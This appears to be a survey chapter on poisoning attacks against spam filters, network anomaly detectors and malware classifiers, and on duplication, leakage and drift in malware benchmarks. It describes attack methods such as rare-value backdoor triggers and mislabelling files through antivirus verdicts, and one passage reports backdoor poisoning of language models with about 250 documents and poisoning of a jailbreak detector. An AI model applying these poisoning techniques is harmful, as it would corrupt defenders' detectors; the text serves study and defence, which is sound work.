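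The targeted attack is harder to notice because other mail keeps arriving as usual. Users will soon complain if a filter blocks a third of all legitimate mail, but if it blocks a single bid, the recipient may not complain because they don't know that anyone sent it.

### One large injection or slow growth

The natural measure of the dose for a network monitor is the amount of extra traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned an anomaly detector in *Antidote* (2009). Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in detail.

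The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which measurements vary most. Traffic on the links of a large network tends to rise and fall together over the day and the week, so a few such directions account for most of the normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside these directions.

The attacker in these experiments planned to flood one network route with traffic. During the week when the detector collected its training data, he sent varying amounts of junk traffic along that route. The detector learned to treat large swings there as normal, so the later flood no longer stood out.

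The traffic came from Abilene, a US research network, in 2004. Nelson trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. He had picked two weeks in which the detector worked especially well, so this baseline is favourable.

Poisoning worked better when the attacker could see more of the network. An attacker who could watch only the link where his route entered the network increased the share of missed floods to 28% by adding enough junk traffic to raise the average on the affected links by 10%. With the same amount of junk traffic, an attacker who could watch every link increased the share to 38%, and with a rise of about 30% in average traffic, he increased it to more than 90%. Nelson thought it unlikely that a real attacker could see the whole network,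 and he expected an operator to notice that much junk traffic.

An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several weeks. In this version, the detector was retrained every week after discarding all the traffic it had flagged. The attacker began with a small amount of junk and increased it by a fixed percentage each week. Because a little junk entered the training data each time, the detector let slightly more through the following week, much as in the attack on a moving mean.

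With growth of 5% a week, the group measured a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to reach the same result but was harder to notice. These figures do not show that slow poisoning is more effective than a single injection, because the two tests used different data. For the slow attack, Nelson simulated traffic that repeated the same daily and weekly pattern. He had to do this because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. On a real network like that, an operator would have trouble telling the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary failures.

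The group also built a more robust detector, called Antidote. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate considerably. Antidote instead uses the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the values from their own median. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians. For any given amount of junk traffic, the attacker's success rate was about half that against the original detector.

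Antidote was only slightly worse than the original detector on clean data, and it was already better with 5% extra traffic. Some of the junk had produced measurements far from all the normal ones, and medians resist that kind of contamination best. But the attacks were still designed for the original detector. The method that had worked best against ordinary PCA, in which the attacker could see every link, was the least effective against Antidote. An attacker who designed junk traffic for Antidote might do better, so the halving is probably an optimistic estimate.

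### Rare values as triggers

The spam and network attacks made the detector worse at classifying inputs that would have existed anyway. With a backdoor, the attacker also controls the later input. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues) describes the clean-label backdoors that Severi and colleagues built for malware classifiers in 2021. The attacker places a trigger, a set of particular feature values, only in harmless programs, so that the model learns to associate it with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

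In one strategy, Severi and colleagues built the trigger from values that are rare in ordinary programs. The ridge formula from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose that 100 poisoned programs, all labelled harmless, contain a value that occurs nowhere else in the training set. With L = 10, the value gets a weight of −0.91, so its presence counts as strong evidence that a file is harmless. If the value also occurs in 1,000 other harmless programs and 1,000 malicious ones, the same 100 poisoned programs give it a weight of only about −0.05.

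A trigger works because it is rare, but its rarity might also expose it, since an operator could look for unusual values shared by otherwise unrelated files. Later attackers have tried to reduce other signs of the backdoor. Yudin and colleagues describe an attack called Jigsaw, whose trigger works only on a chosen subset of malware, so a tester who adds the trigger to other malware will see the detector behave normally.

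Unusual values can also help the poisoned programs get into the training set, because a drift detector may mistake the programs for new software and pass them on for retraining.

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

Malware researchers have often assumed that the attacker knows a great deal about the detector. In *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) tested attackers of three strengths against Android detectors. The weakest added random features and labels, while the strongest knew the detector's whole feature set and could manipulate almost all the features used in training. Results for the strongest attacker are useful as a worst case, but a company that keeps its detector secret may doubt that they apply.

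Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, removed that assumption by attacking the labels. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector, its features or its training data, and can only alter files, submit them to antivirus engines and see the verdicts. This is enough to poison the detector if its developers collect files submitted by strangers and label them with antivirus verdicts.

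The attack works because antivirus engines depend heavily on signatures, short patterns of bytes that occur in known malware, while a trained detector usually combines information from the whole file. A small change can therefore reverse an engine's label while hardly changing the information the detector uses. Yang and colleagues made changes that caused engines to label malware as harmless and harmless programs as malicious. The detector then trained on familiar-looking files with the wrong labels.

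One mislabelled file might not change a detector's verdict, so they also made near-copies of each file, with small random differences. Removing exact duplicates leaves all of these near-copies in the training set.

Yang and colleagues trained eight detectors on 70% of a set of 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious. Between them, the detectors used six kinds of features, including file statistics, raw bytes, program instructions and images made from a file's bytes. The attacks had 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, which all the detectors had classified correctly beforehand. They counted an attack as successful if a retrained detector misclassified the original, unaltered target. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus engines together.

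| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

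Five files per target were enough for more than half of the attacks to succeed, and later additions had less effect. The ridge weight k/(k + L) rises in the same way, and with L = 2.7 it comes within about one percentage point of all five results for Defender's labels. This match does not test the formula, because the share of targets misclassified is not a feature weight. The results for 13 engines also fit less well. But both cases show why the first few copies in a sparsely populated region matter most.

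The averages combine detectors with very different success rates. With five files per target and labels from 13 engines, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against one image-based detector and 23% against another. Using more files per target did not always raise the success rate. Against one detector that reads raw bytes, it was 97% with 25 files, 70% with 50 and 87% with 100. The theory gives no reason to expect this dip, so it is probably due to chance differences between training runs. The general trend is clear, but any single figure could be off by ten percentage points or more.

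Yang and colleagues emphasise that their attack caused detectors to misclassify 92.08% of the targets with a poisoning rate of only 0.06% per target. They measured this with all 60 targets poisoned at once, which took about 6,000 files, or 3.7% of the training data. The evidence for attacks on a single target comes from two files, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With five poisoned files and labels from 13 engines, four of the eight detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program. With 100 poisoned files, all eight misclassified both. A few poisoned files can therefore work without poisoning for other targets, but two targets are too few to give a success rate.

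Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the attack. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware found, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%, though some individual detectors lost up to about half a point. The average drop was largest in tests that poisoned a single target and smaller in those with 60 targets, which suggests that much of the variation was noise. The test set held about 48,000 files, so even 60 wrong verdicts would be about 0.12% of the total.

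The group then tested six existing defences against the highest dose. The strongest, which removes training examples with suspicious loss values, reduced the attack's average success rate from 92.08% to 82.14% when the labels came from 13 engines. Five of the six methods discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. This was more than the number of poisoned files, so a method that ranked them correctly could have removed them all. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the poisoned files being valid programs with normal-looking features, where only the label is wrong.

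#### What the VirusTotal submissions confirmed

The 13 engines stood in for VirusTotal, which uses more than 70. A file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines classified it as harmless. This rule makes it hard to pass malware off as harmless, but a single false alarm is enough to get a harmless program labelled malicious. Dataset builders who use VirusTotal commonly require about ten detections before they label a file malicious.

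To test the altered files against such a rule, Yang and colleagues submitted 30 harmless programs and 30 malicious ones to VirusTotal, each in its original and altered form. On average, no engines flagged the original harmless programs, but 25.9 flagged the altered versions. That is well above the usual threshold, so a dataset built from these reports would typically label the altered harmless programs as malicious. This confirms that an attacker can get a harmless program falsely labelled on the real service, at least for programs of this kind.

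The submissions did not confirm the opposite attack. The average number of engines that flagged the malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but it would still be labeled malicious under any common rule. Yang and colleagues estimate that changing the verdicts of about 70 engines would still require altering only a tiny part of a file. They did not test this, and each additional engine could make the changes easier to detect. The success rates for hidden malware apply to labels from one engine or from 13, and there is no evidence yet that they hold for VirusTotal.

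### Number or share

Yang and colleagues used one training set in their main experiment, and 100 poisoned files made up 0.06% of it. Because they did not vary the size of the training set, their results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned files or on their share of the data. An operator with ten times as much data therefore cannot tell whether an attacker would still need 100 files or would need 1,000.

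The SpamBayes experiments used training sets of different sizes. Nelson reports in his dissertation that the general attack made the filter unusable at a poisoning rate of about 1%, both with 10,000 messages and with 2,000, where 1% is about 20 messages. This suggests that the effect depends on the share of poisoned messages rather than their number. However, the two sets also differed in composition, since spam made up half of the larger set and three-quarters of the smaller one.

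Under the filter's formula, the answer can differ from word to word. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, half of it spam, gives a score of about 0.66 to a word that occurs in 1% of the legitimate mail and in no other spam. That score counts as evidence of spam. In a training set of 100,000, the same 101 messages raise the word's score only to about 0.17, because ten times as many legitimate messages contain it. The attacker would need about ten times as many attack messages to have the same effect.

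If a word occurs in exactly one legitimate message in each training set, the 101 attack messages raise its score to about 0.99 in both. The additional 90,000 messages do not contain the word, so they do not dilute the attack.

The attacker therefore has to outweigh the honest data about the particular thing he wants to change. He needs a roughly constant share of the training set if that data grows with the set, as in an attack on common words, and a roughly constant number of examples if it does not, as in a backdoor with a rare trigger. Targeted attacks can be of either kind, since the training set may contain thousands of correctly labelled examples similar to the target or none. Yang and colleagues' averages do not separate targets by how many such examples they had, which would have been a useful test of this explanation.

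Research on language models supports the view that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant as the training set grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

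This result is a good reason not to rely on a large training set to protect a detector against backdoors. Collecting ten times as many files does not necessarily make a rare trigger harder to plant. The result also makes very low poisoning rates less reassuring, because 250 documents are a tiny share of the text used to train a language model.

A given detector might withstand 250 poisoned examples or fail with fewer. Yang and colleagues succeeded with five files in many cases, using a different kind of attack on different models. The finding also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to change the verdict on common inputs, where more clean data does help. Some detectors are trained with a penalty that grows with the size of the training set, as in the version of ridge regression that averages its errors, so even a rare trigger needs more copies as the data grows. Settling the question for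 a given detector would require an experiment that keeps the number of poisoned files fixed and adds clean data, first unrelated to the target and then closely related to it. None of the detector experiments described here did this.

An attacker can also submit fewer poisoned examples than the model ends up training on. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines a pipeline that turns a few newly reported jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety rules) into many training examples for a prompt detector, and finds that it also multiplies poisoned reports. With 1% of the training data poisoned, false positive rates were as high as 100% on targeted kinds of harmless prompts, and false negative rates were as high as 96%.

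### Would the data have reached training?

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. Nelson and colleagues assume that an attacker could do the same, which they call the contamination assumption, and they give reasons for it. If an organisation retrains on all its mail, it will train on whatever the attacker sends. If people label the mail by hand, they will correctly mark the attacker's messages as spam, and the filter will still train on them. If the filter trains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that it gets wrong. They did not consider that someone might check the training data and delete a message containing 90,000 unconnected words.

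Yudin and colleagues start even later in the process, assuming that the attacker has already poisoned the model by some other means. They ask how an operator might recognise inputs that contain the trigger. This is a sensible way to test a last line of defence, but it does not show how often an attacker would succeed in poisoning the model.

The route through antivirus labels is more concrete. VirusTotal's paying customers can download files that strangers have submitted, along with the engines' reports. Yang and colleagues name public collections of malware data, including the widely used EMBER, whose labels come from VirusTotal. But they did not follow a file from submission to someone else's training set. They note that a real developer might check where files came from, remove near-copies, scan files again later or have people review them. Any of these steps could reduce the number of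 poisoned files. For example, if an attacker submitted 100 near-copies and the developer kept only one, that would be fewer than the five used in the experiment's smallest test.

The experiments also cannot show whether attackers are trying this, though Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that look very much like the attacks on SpamBayes. None of them advertises anything. Three contain many different rare words, and he thinks that training on these emails would probably turn the words into signs of spam. The fourth repeats its words more often, perhaps to get past rules that reject messages with too many different words. Poisoning would explain the missing advertisements, but so would a spammer testing which addresses work or a program that failed to insert the advertisement.

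Chen and colleagues looked at malicious Android apps that a classifier had wrongly called harmless. One app, under the name of an office program, declared seven permissions it never used. When the researchers deleted those declarations, the classifier recognised the app as malicious. If such an app entered a training set with the label "harmless", it would poison the next model. But the unused permissions already helped it get past the current model, so we cannot tell from them whether its author was thinking about training data.

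## Laboratory studies of duplicates and rare families without an attacker

Malware collections contain many near-identical files even when nobody is trying to poison a detector. Developers of Android malware often repackage an existing malicious app instead of writing a new one, so one family may appear in a collection hundreds of times and another only once. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) examined four widely used collections in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* and found that the ten largest families made up more than 70% of the malware in each.

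Suppose a collection holds 900 near-identical files from one family and ten different files from each of ten other families. Misclassifying the large family adds 900 errors to the *loss*, the total penalty that training minimises, while misclassifying a small family adds only ten. A model too simple to fit everything will therefore fit the large family and may fit the others poorly.

On the same 1,000 files, a model that recognises only the large family is right on 90% of them. Scored by family, it recognises 1 in 11, or 9%. If the tester keeps one file from each group of copies, 101 files remain and the score is 1%. A model that misses only the large family scores 10%, 91% and 99% on the same three measures.

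Zhao and colleagues give a formula that connects the scores with and without copies:

measured score = (1 − d) × (score on distinct files) + d × (score on surplus copies)

Here d is the share of all files that are surplus copies, 899/1,000 in the example. The first model's measured score is 0.101 × 0.0099 + 0.899 × 1, or 0.90, and almost all of it comes from the copies.

Splitting the files at random into training and test data causes another distortion, called *leakage*. Copies of the same file end up in both sets, and the model can classify test files correctly because it has already trained on them. Its test score is then a poor predictor of how well it will detect new malware.

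### What counts as a copy

Curators usually find duplicates by comparing file hashes (checksums), which match only for exact copies. Two Android apps with identical code but different version numbers and signing certificates have different hashes. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared apps by their compiled code, by the sequence of instructions in it, and by its calls to system functions. The table gives the number of distinct malicious apps left in three of the collections under each definition of a duplicate.

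| Two apps are copies if they share | Drebin | AMD | RmvDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole file | 5,560 | 24,553 | 9,133 |
| the compiled code | 3,559 | 19,205 | 8,893 |
| the sequence of instructions | 2,859 | 12,863 | 6,122 |
| the calls to system functions | 2,646 | 11,735 | 5,453 |

The definition of a duplicate can matter even more for a single family. In the AMD collection, only 0.27% of the apps in the Mecor family shared their compiled code with another app, but 97.58% shared their sequence of instructions.

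Two apps with the same features are the same input to a detector, even if their files differ. After Zhao and colleagues kept only one app for each version of the compiled code, 27% of the malware from the Drebin collection still had the same features as another app.

A similarity cut-off also catches near-identical copies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, used one to audit ten collections of malware images. In most of these, each byte of a program becomes a grey pixel, and an image classifier learns to recognise the family or type of malware from the texture. They gave each image a *perceptual hash*, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little, and treated two images as near-copies if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. They then merged overlapping pairs, so if A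 matches B and B matches C, all three are in one group.

A loose cut-off could match unrelated programs. In five of the seven collections that Larson and Leach later used for training, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs. They also had the original programs for a collection called MOTIF, and the matched ones were far more alike, byte for byte, than other programs from the same family. But a long chain of matching pairs could still link very different images. If ten images each differ from the next by four bits, the first and last may differ by 36 of the 64 bits, so a gradually changing family could end up as one group.

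The number of near-copies also depends on which features the detector uses. When Larson and Leach turned the MOTIF programs into images, 19.7% had a near-copy, compared with 2.2% of the lists of file properties computed from the same programs. Programs that otherwise differ can share headers and padding, which look much the same when turned into pixels.

### Copies in both training and test data

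To measure the effect of leakage, Larson and Leach trained image classifiers on a random 80/20 split and again on a split that kept only one image from each group of copies. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a small family counts as much as a large one.

| Collection | Test images with a copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, one image per group | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in macro-F1 (points) |
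|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 (not significant) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Dumpware10 | 15% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |
| AndroDex | 44% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| MaleVis | 51% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 | 11.1 |

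(For Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny, the share of copied test images refers to the split that the creators published.)

Comparing file hashes would not have prevented the drop on MalNet-Tiny, because its creators had already removed every repeated file and 14.9% of the test images were still pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image.

Larson and Leach describe Malimg as one of two collections with little or no leakage, but by their own count a third of its test images had a near-copy in training. Accuracy on Malimg hardly fell without these copies because the task is easy anyway, as the 99.1% shows. Leakage inflates a score only if the model does worse on new images than on copied ones. On MalNet-Tiny, the model did 21 points worse on new images, even after Larson and Leach adjusted for differences in the mix of families.

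Most of these classifiers only had to name the family or type of a program already known to be malware. AndroDex is the only collection in the table that tests whether a model can separate harmful programs from harmless ones. It had the smallest of the significant drops, and the drop was significant for only one of the three networks Larson and Leach tried.

Zhao and colleagues had also found a small effect on detection. They trained a detector with Drebin's features on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Its scores were at most about 1.3 points higher with copies than without, an effect they called marginal. But the detector already scored around 96%, so copies could not have raised its scores much. Many apps with identical features also remained in the data "without copies". In the Drebin collection, 57% of the malware shared its features with another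 app before copies were removed, and 27% still did afterwards.

New Android malware detectors typically report F1 scores of around 95% (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026, a literature review), so even a difference of a point or two can decide which looks best. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) compares two models before and after removing test apps with the same features as a training app. Removing these apps reversed the models' ranking in seven of eight time windows.

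Liu and colleagues trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, and about 10% to 40% of the test apps were still copies. By contrast, when Larson and Leach split MOTIF by date, only 2.3% of test images had a near-copy in training, compared with about 18% in random splits. Testers who split by date therefore still need to check for copies.

### Copies within the training data

There is less evidence that copies in training make a detector neglect rare families. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) tested eight detectors on 4,800 malicious and 4,800 harmless apps. They counted apps as copies if they called the same system functions equally often, and removing these left 2,588 malicious and 4,291 harmless apps. About 2% of the malware groups had more than ten members, but those groups held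 roughly 30% of the malware.

Training without copies raised *kappa* for six of the eight detectors. Kappa is 1 if a detector's verdicts agree perfectly with the labels and 0 if they agree no better than chance. The largest gain was from 0.73 to 0.85, while Drebin, the best detector, fell from 0.91 to 0.90. Removing copies from the test data as well lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.08 for six detectors, probably because they had been good at recognising the large groups of copies.

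Molina-Coronado and colleagues conclude that duplicates in the training data had made the models ignore small groups. Their figures only partly support this, because the false positive rate fell for six detectors but the share of malware found rose for only three. They also give no results by family, so the improvement may have had little to do with rare malware.

Zhao and colleagues trained one detector on distinct apps from the Drebin collection and another on a set of the same size in which half of the malware came from the surplus copies. They tested both on the same distinct apps. With nine harmless apps for every malicious one in both training and testing, the first detector missed 8.3% of the malware and the second missed 11.5%. That is nearly 40% more missed malware, which might matter to an operator, though a slightly larger share of the second detector's alarms were real.

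Because the two training sets were the same size, the copies had replaced other malware. Larson and Leach tested whether the copies or the missing variety caused the damage. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.7 points on three of five collections when copies replaced distinct images. It changed by at most 1.3 points when Larson and Leach kept every distinct image and added its copies, which made the training sets 1.2 to 2.3 times as large. For these networks, the loss of variety did more harm than the extra weight of the copies. But Larson and Leach measured overall accuracy, which could hide lower accuracy on a few small families.

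Copies had a larger effect when Zhao and colleagues grouped malware into families with clustering, which sorts apps by similarity without labels. With one common method, agreement with the known families in the AMD collection was 73% with copies included and 93% when no two apps made the same system calls. In the Drebin collection, however, including copies of compiled code raised agreement from 68% to 76%. The number of copies in the data may therefore change which new families an analyst finds by clustering.

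### Scoring and weighting by family

Separate scores for each family can reveal poor detection that an average hides, but scores for small families are imprecise. If a detector finds eight of ten files from a family, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. In MOTIF, 131 of the 454 families have only one sample. A single sample cannot be in both the training and the test data, so Larson and Leach left these families out of training.

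Family scores also depend on how people name families. Malimg contains a group of near-identical images, of which 800 are labeled Yuner.A and 106 are labeled Autorun.K. A model that always predicts Yuner.A for this group is right on 88% of the images but wrong on every Autorun.K image, even though the two may be the same family.

Removing copies does not give families equal weight. Only one of the 900 near-identical files in the example would remain, compared with ten from each of the other families, so the model might now perform poorly on the large family. To give all families equal weight, the operator can multiply the loss on each file by 1/n, where n is the number of files from its family. A file from a small family then counts as much as 90 files from the large one. *Oversampling*, which repeats the files of the small families until each family has 900, has practically the same effect.

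Oversampling cannot make up for a lack of different examples. Molina-Coronado and colleagues cut the malware in the training data from 3,360 apps to about 336 and kept the number of harmless apps the same. The share of malware that the Drebin detector found fell from 95% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues kept the number of malicious apps at 2,491 and raised the number of harmless ones from 2,491 to 22,419. The share of malware that their detector found fell from 97% to 92%. The experiments used different data, but they suggest that a shortage of malware to learn from does more harm than an imbalance between malicious and harmless apps.

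Zhao and colleagues also found that balanced training made alarms less reliable. On test data with nine harmless apps for every malicious one, 58% of the alarms were real after balanced training, compared with 91% after training at the realistic ratio. Accuracy is a poor guide to this trade-off. Illes (2022) points out in *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance*, a master's project, that a detector that never flags anything is 97% accurate if 3% of files are malware. Illes also cites evidence that rebalancing training data can lead to overfitting and loss of information.

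Oversampling a rare class also gives more weight to every mislabelled example in it. Suppose one of the ten files from a small family is actually harmless, and the training set contains 50 similar programs with the correct label. After oversampling, 90 copies of the wrong label outweigh the 50 correct ones. In the ridge classifier described earlier, with L = 10, the weight of a feature found only in these programs would rise from −0.80 to 0.27, so the classifier would treat the feature as a sign of malware instead of harmless software. Weighting by family has the same effect, so either method greatly helps an attacker who gets one false example into a rare class.

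Both methods also discard information about how common each threat is. Suppose next week brings 1,000 malicious files in the same mix as the example. One model recognises 99% of the large family and nothing else, so it misses 109 files. Another recognises all the small families and 80% of the large one, so it misses 180. The second model's detection rate averaged over families is 98%, against 9% for the first, but it misses 71 more files. An operator might still prefer the second model if the large family only shows unwanted advertisements and one of the small ones is ransomware. The counts are useful only if the collection resembles what users encounter, and a collection built from submitted files may not.

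Recognising copies can be useful in deployment. Liu and colleagues built a detector that uses the labels of known copies. An operator who looks up repeated inputs needs the model only for the rest, and can test the lookup and the model separately. Including copies in a test overestimates how well the model will handle new malware, but if they are removed, the test underestimates how well the whole system will handle repetitive traffic.

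Classifying an input by looking up its copies works only if the copies' labels agree. In MaleX, a collection of about a million Windows programs, Larson and Leach found 17,317 programs in groups of identical images that included both malware and harmless software. No model can distinguish the malware from the harmless software in these groups using the images alone.

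## Time-ordered tests: how detectors age and what drift monitors notice

Besides putting copies in both the training and test sets, a random split lets a detector train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. Suppose a tester pools apps from 2013 to 2016 and trains a detector on a random 80% of them. When the detector classifies a test app from 2014, it has already learned from apps that came out two years later. A deployed detector never has this advantage, so a random split cannot show how fast a detector gets worse after training.

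Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that bad time splits and unrealistic class ratios had inflated many published results in Android malware detection, where F1 scores of up to 0.99 had made the problem look solved. They proposed constraints on time and class ratio, built them into an open-source testing framework, and used it to re-examine three published classifiers on 129,000 apps.

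In a time-ordered test, every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and malicious apps should also come from the same period. If the malware is from 2016 and the harmless apps are from 2014, a classifier can score well by telling the years apart, just as the classifier of Arp and colleagues scored well by recognising app stores.

Under the class-ratio rule, test data should contain about the same proportion of malware as the detector will meet in use. Suppose a detector finds 90% of malware and flags 1% of harmless apps. The same detector would have an F1 score of 0.94 if half of the test apps were malicious, 0.90 if a tenth were, and 0.62 if a hundredth were.

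### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. It classes 369,906 of them as malicious because at least four VirusTotal engines flagged them, and the rest as harmless because none did. It leaves out apps flagged by one to three engines.

Researchers trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. Two of the four, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The researchers then froze the models and tested them on apps from later years.

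| Classifier | Malware missed, 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 | Harmless apps flagged, 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Neural network | 2.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Linear classifier | 4.8% | 55.6% | 69.9% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| XGBoost | 2.2% | 53.8% | 68.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

All four models ended up missing about two-thirds of the malware, while the share of harmless apps they flagged fell. An operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen it drop and could easily have mistaken that for an improvement.

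The averages weight each year equally and hide large differences between years. F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, and fell again in 2024. LightGBM's miss rate for 2016 and 2017 has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. If nearly all of that variation is between the two years, the model missed roughly 20% to 30% of the malware in 2016 and 70% to 80% in 2017.

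Some of the later fall in F1 comes from a shortage of malicious apps rather than from ageing. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found only 794 malicious ones for 2024 and 23 for 2025. A detector whose error rates stayed at LightGBM's averages for 2018 to 2025 would have an F1 score of 0.52 on the apps from 2022, 0.34 on those from 2024 and 0.03 on those from 2025, purely because malware makes up a smaller share of the later apps. The miss rate doesn't depend on the class ratio, but with only 23 malicious apps, the 2025 figure is very imprecise. One more miss that year would raise the average miss rate for 2018 to 2025 by half a percentage point.

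The labels were also least stable in 2017, the year of the sharpest fall. When Haque and colleagues looked up that year's malware again, 5% of it counted as harmless, and for 24% the number of detections had dropped by more than half. In every other year except 2018, less than 1% had been relabeled as harmless. Wrong labels may explain part of the 2017 fall, but not a miss rate of 70%. Models trained on malware that more engines had agreed on also aged badly.

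LAMDA breaks the time rule in one respect. It selects its 4,561 features using apps from all years, although the later apps were not available in 2014. This could have raised or lowered the miss rates.

### How far the figures carry over

Detectors age at different rates on different collections. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on 2012 apps from API Graph, an older collection. The model missed 22% of the malware from 2013, 48% from 2014, and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018, so it aged quickly and then stopped getting worse.

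Published figures differ even for the same detector. *Moirae* (2026) reports that CL-Malware, a detector that updates itself through active learning, has an accuracy of 92.5% on apps from 2017 and 61.5% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.4% for 2021. Both papers introduce a new system and use CL-Malware for comparison, so neither team had much reason to optimize it. The ten-point gap therefore probably reflects the choice of apps and settings as much as the detector.

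Some detectors raise more false alarms over time instead of missing more malware. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that an earlier detector, retrained through active learning, flagged more and more of LAMDA's harmless apps after 2017, until it missed almost no malware. Retraining therefore does not guarantee stability, as the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also found.

*McNdroid* (2026), a newer collection that also covers 12 years, confirms the long-term decline and shows that models using different kinds of features agree less as malware changes. Growing disagreement might therefore warn of drift without labels.

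A test with only one training period cannot separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of a particular year. For example, 2017 might have been hard even for a model trained in 2016. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a better design to test detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. It trains a model on one year's data and tests it on every later year up to 2025, then repeats this with the next year's data, keeping the size and class ratio of the training sets constant.

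Their data also show that harmless inputs can repeat far more often than harmful ones. In the records for 2017 to 2024, almost half of the harmless entries repeat a name already in the collection, compared with 9% of the malicious ones. If testers left these repeats in, a time-ordered test would mainly underestimate the false positive rate on new domains.

### Known families and new ones

LAMDA doesn't report miss rates by family, but it shows which families changed. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. Six of them, including Airpush and Plankton, kept fairly stable features, while Umpay, Fakeapp and Dnotua changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. Malware that belonged to no recurring family grew from 3.5% of the total in 2013 to 84% in 2021. That growth can't fully explain why detectors age, because the old models did comparatively well in 2021.

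Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) counted misses separately for known and new families of Windows malware in *Trident*. They used BODMAS, a timestamped collection of Windows programs, and trained a decision-tree model on files that appeared by September 2019. The model's features are properties of the file itself, such as its size, its imported functions and how often each byte value occurs. The table gives six of the twelve months they tested, and its last column can be calculated from the other three.

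| Month | Malware from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Missed, all malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.2% |
| January 2020 | 3% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| April 2020 | 5% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| July 2020 | 23% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2020 | 9% | 14.4% | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| September 2020 | 15% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

For most of the year the model was much worse on new families, but these were so rare that they hardly affected the total. The late decline came mainly from families it had trained on, which accounted for 13 of the 17.1 percentage points in September 2020. A monitor that only checks for unfamiliar families would have missed most of this, since the malware belonged to known families but its features had changed.

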